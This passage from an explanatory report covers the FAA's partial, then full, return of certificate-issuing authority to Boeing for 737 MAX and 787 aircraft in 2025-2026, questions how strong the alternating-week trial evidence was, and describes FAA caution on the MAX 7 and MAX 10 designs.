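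In September 2025 the FAA partly restored Boeing's power to issue certificates (FAA, 2025). Boeing and the agency would issue them in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft, which would free FAA inspectors to watch earlier stages of production. The agency had already renewed Boeing's ODA for three years.

Because the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks, the FAA could compare their findings on aircraft from the same factories over the same months. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) said that eight months of data showed comparable findings whoever issued the certificates. From 20 July it let Boeing issue certificates for every MAX and 787, while continuing its own inspections and audits.

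The announcement gives no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how strong this evidence is. Comparable findings could mean that both groups caught the same kinds of fault or that both missed them. Serious faults are too rare for a short trial to compare the groups well on them. Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* that the FAA had capped MAX production at 42 a month before agreeing to 47 in May. At about those rates, each group would have checked at most 170 or so MAXs in eight months. If one aircraft in 200 had a serious fault, each group would expect to see about one. Common, minor faults would allow a much better comparison. A stronger test would have had both groups check some of the same aircraft without seeing each other's results.

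The returned power covers finished aircraft, and the FAA has been more cautious about new designs. It certified the MAX 7, a shorter version, on 3 August 2026, and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the system safety assessments and how pilots respond to warnings (FAA, 2026). In October, Boeing and the agency held their final meeting before the expected approval of the larger MAX 10 (Ostrower, *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10*).
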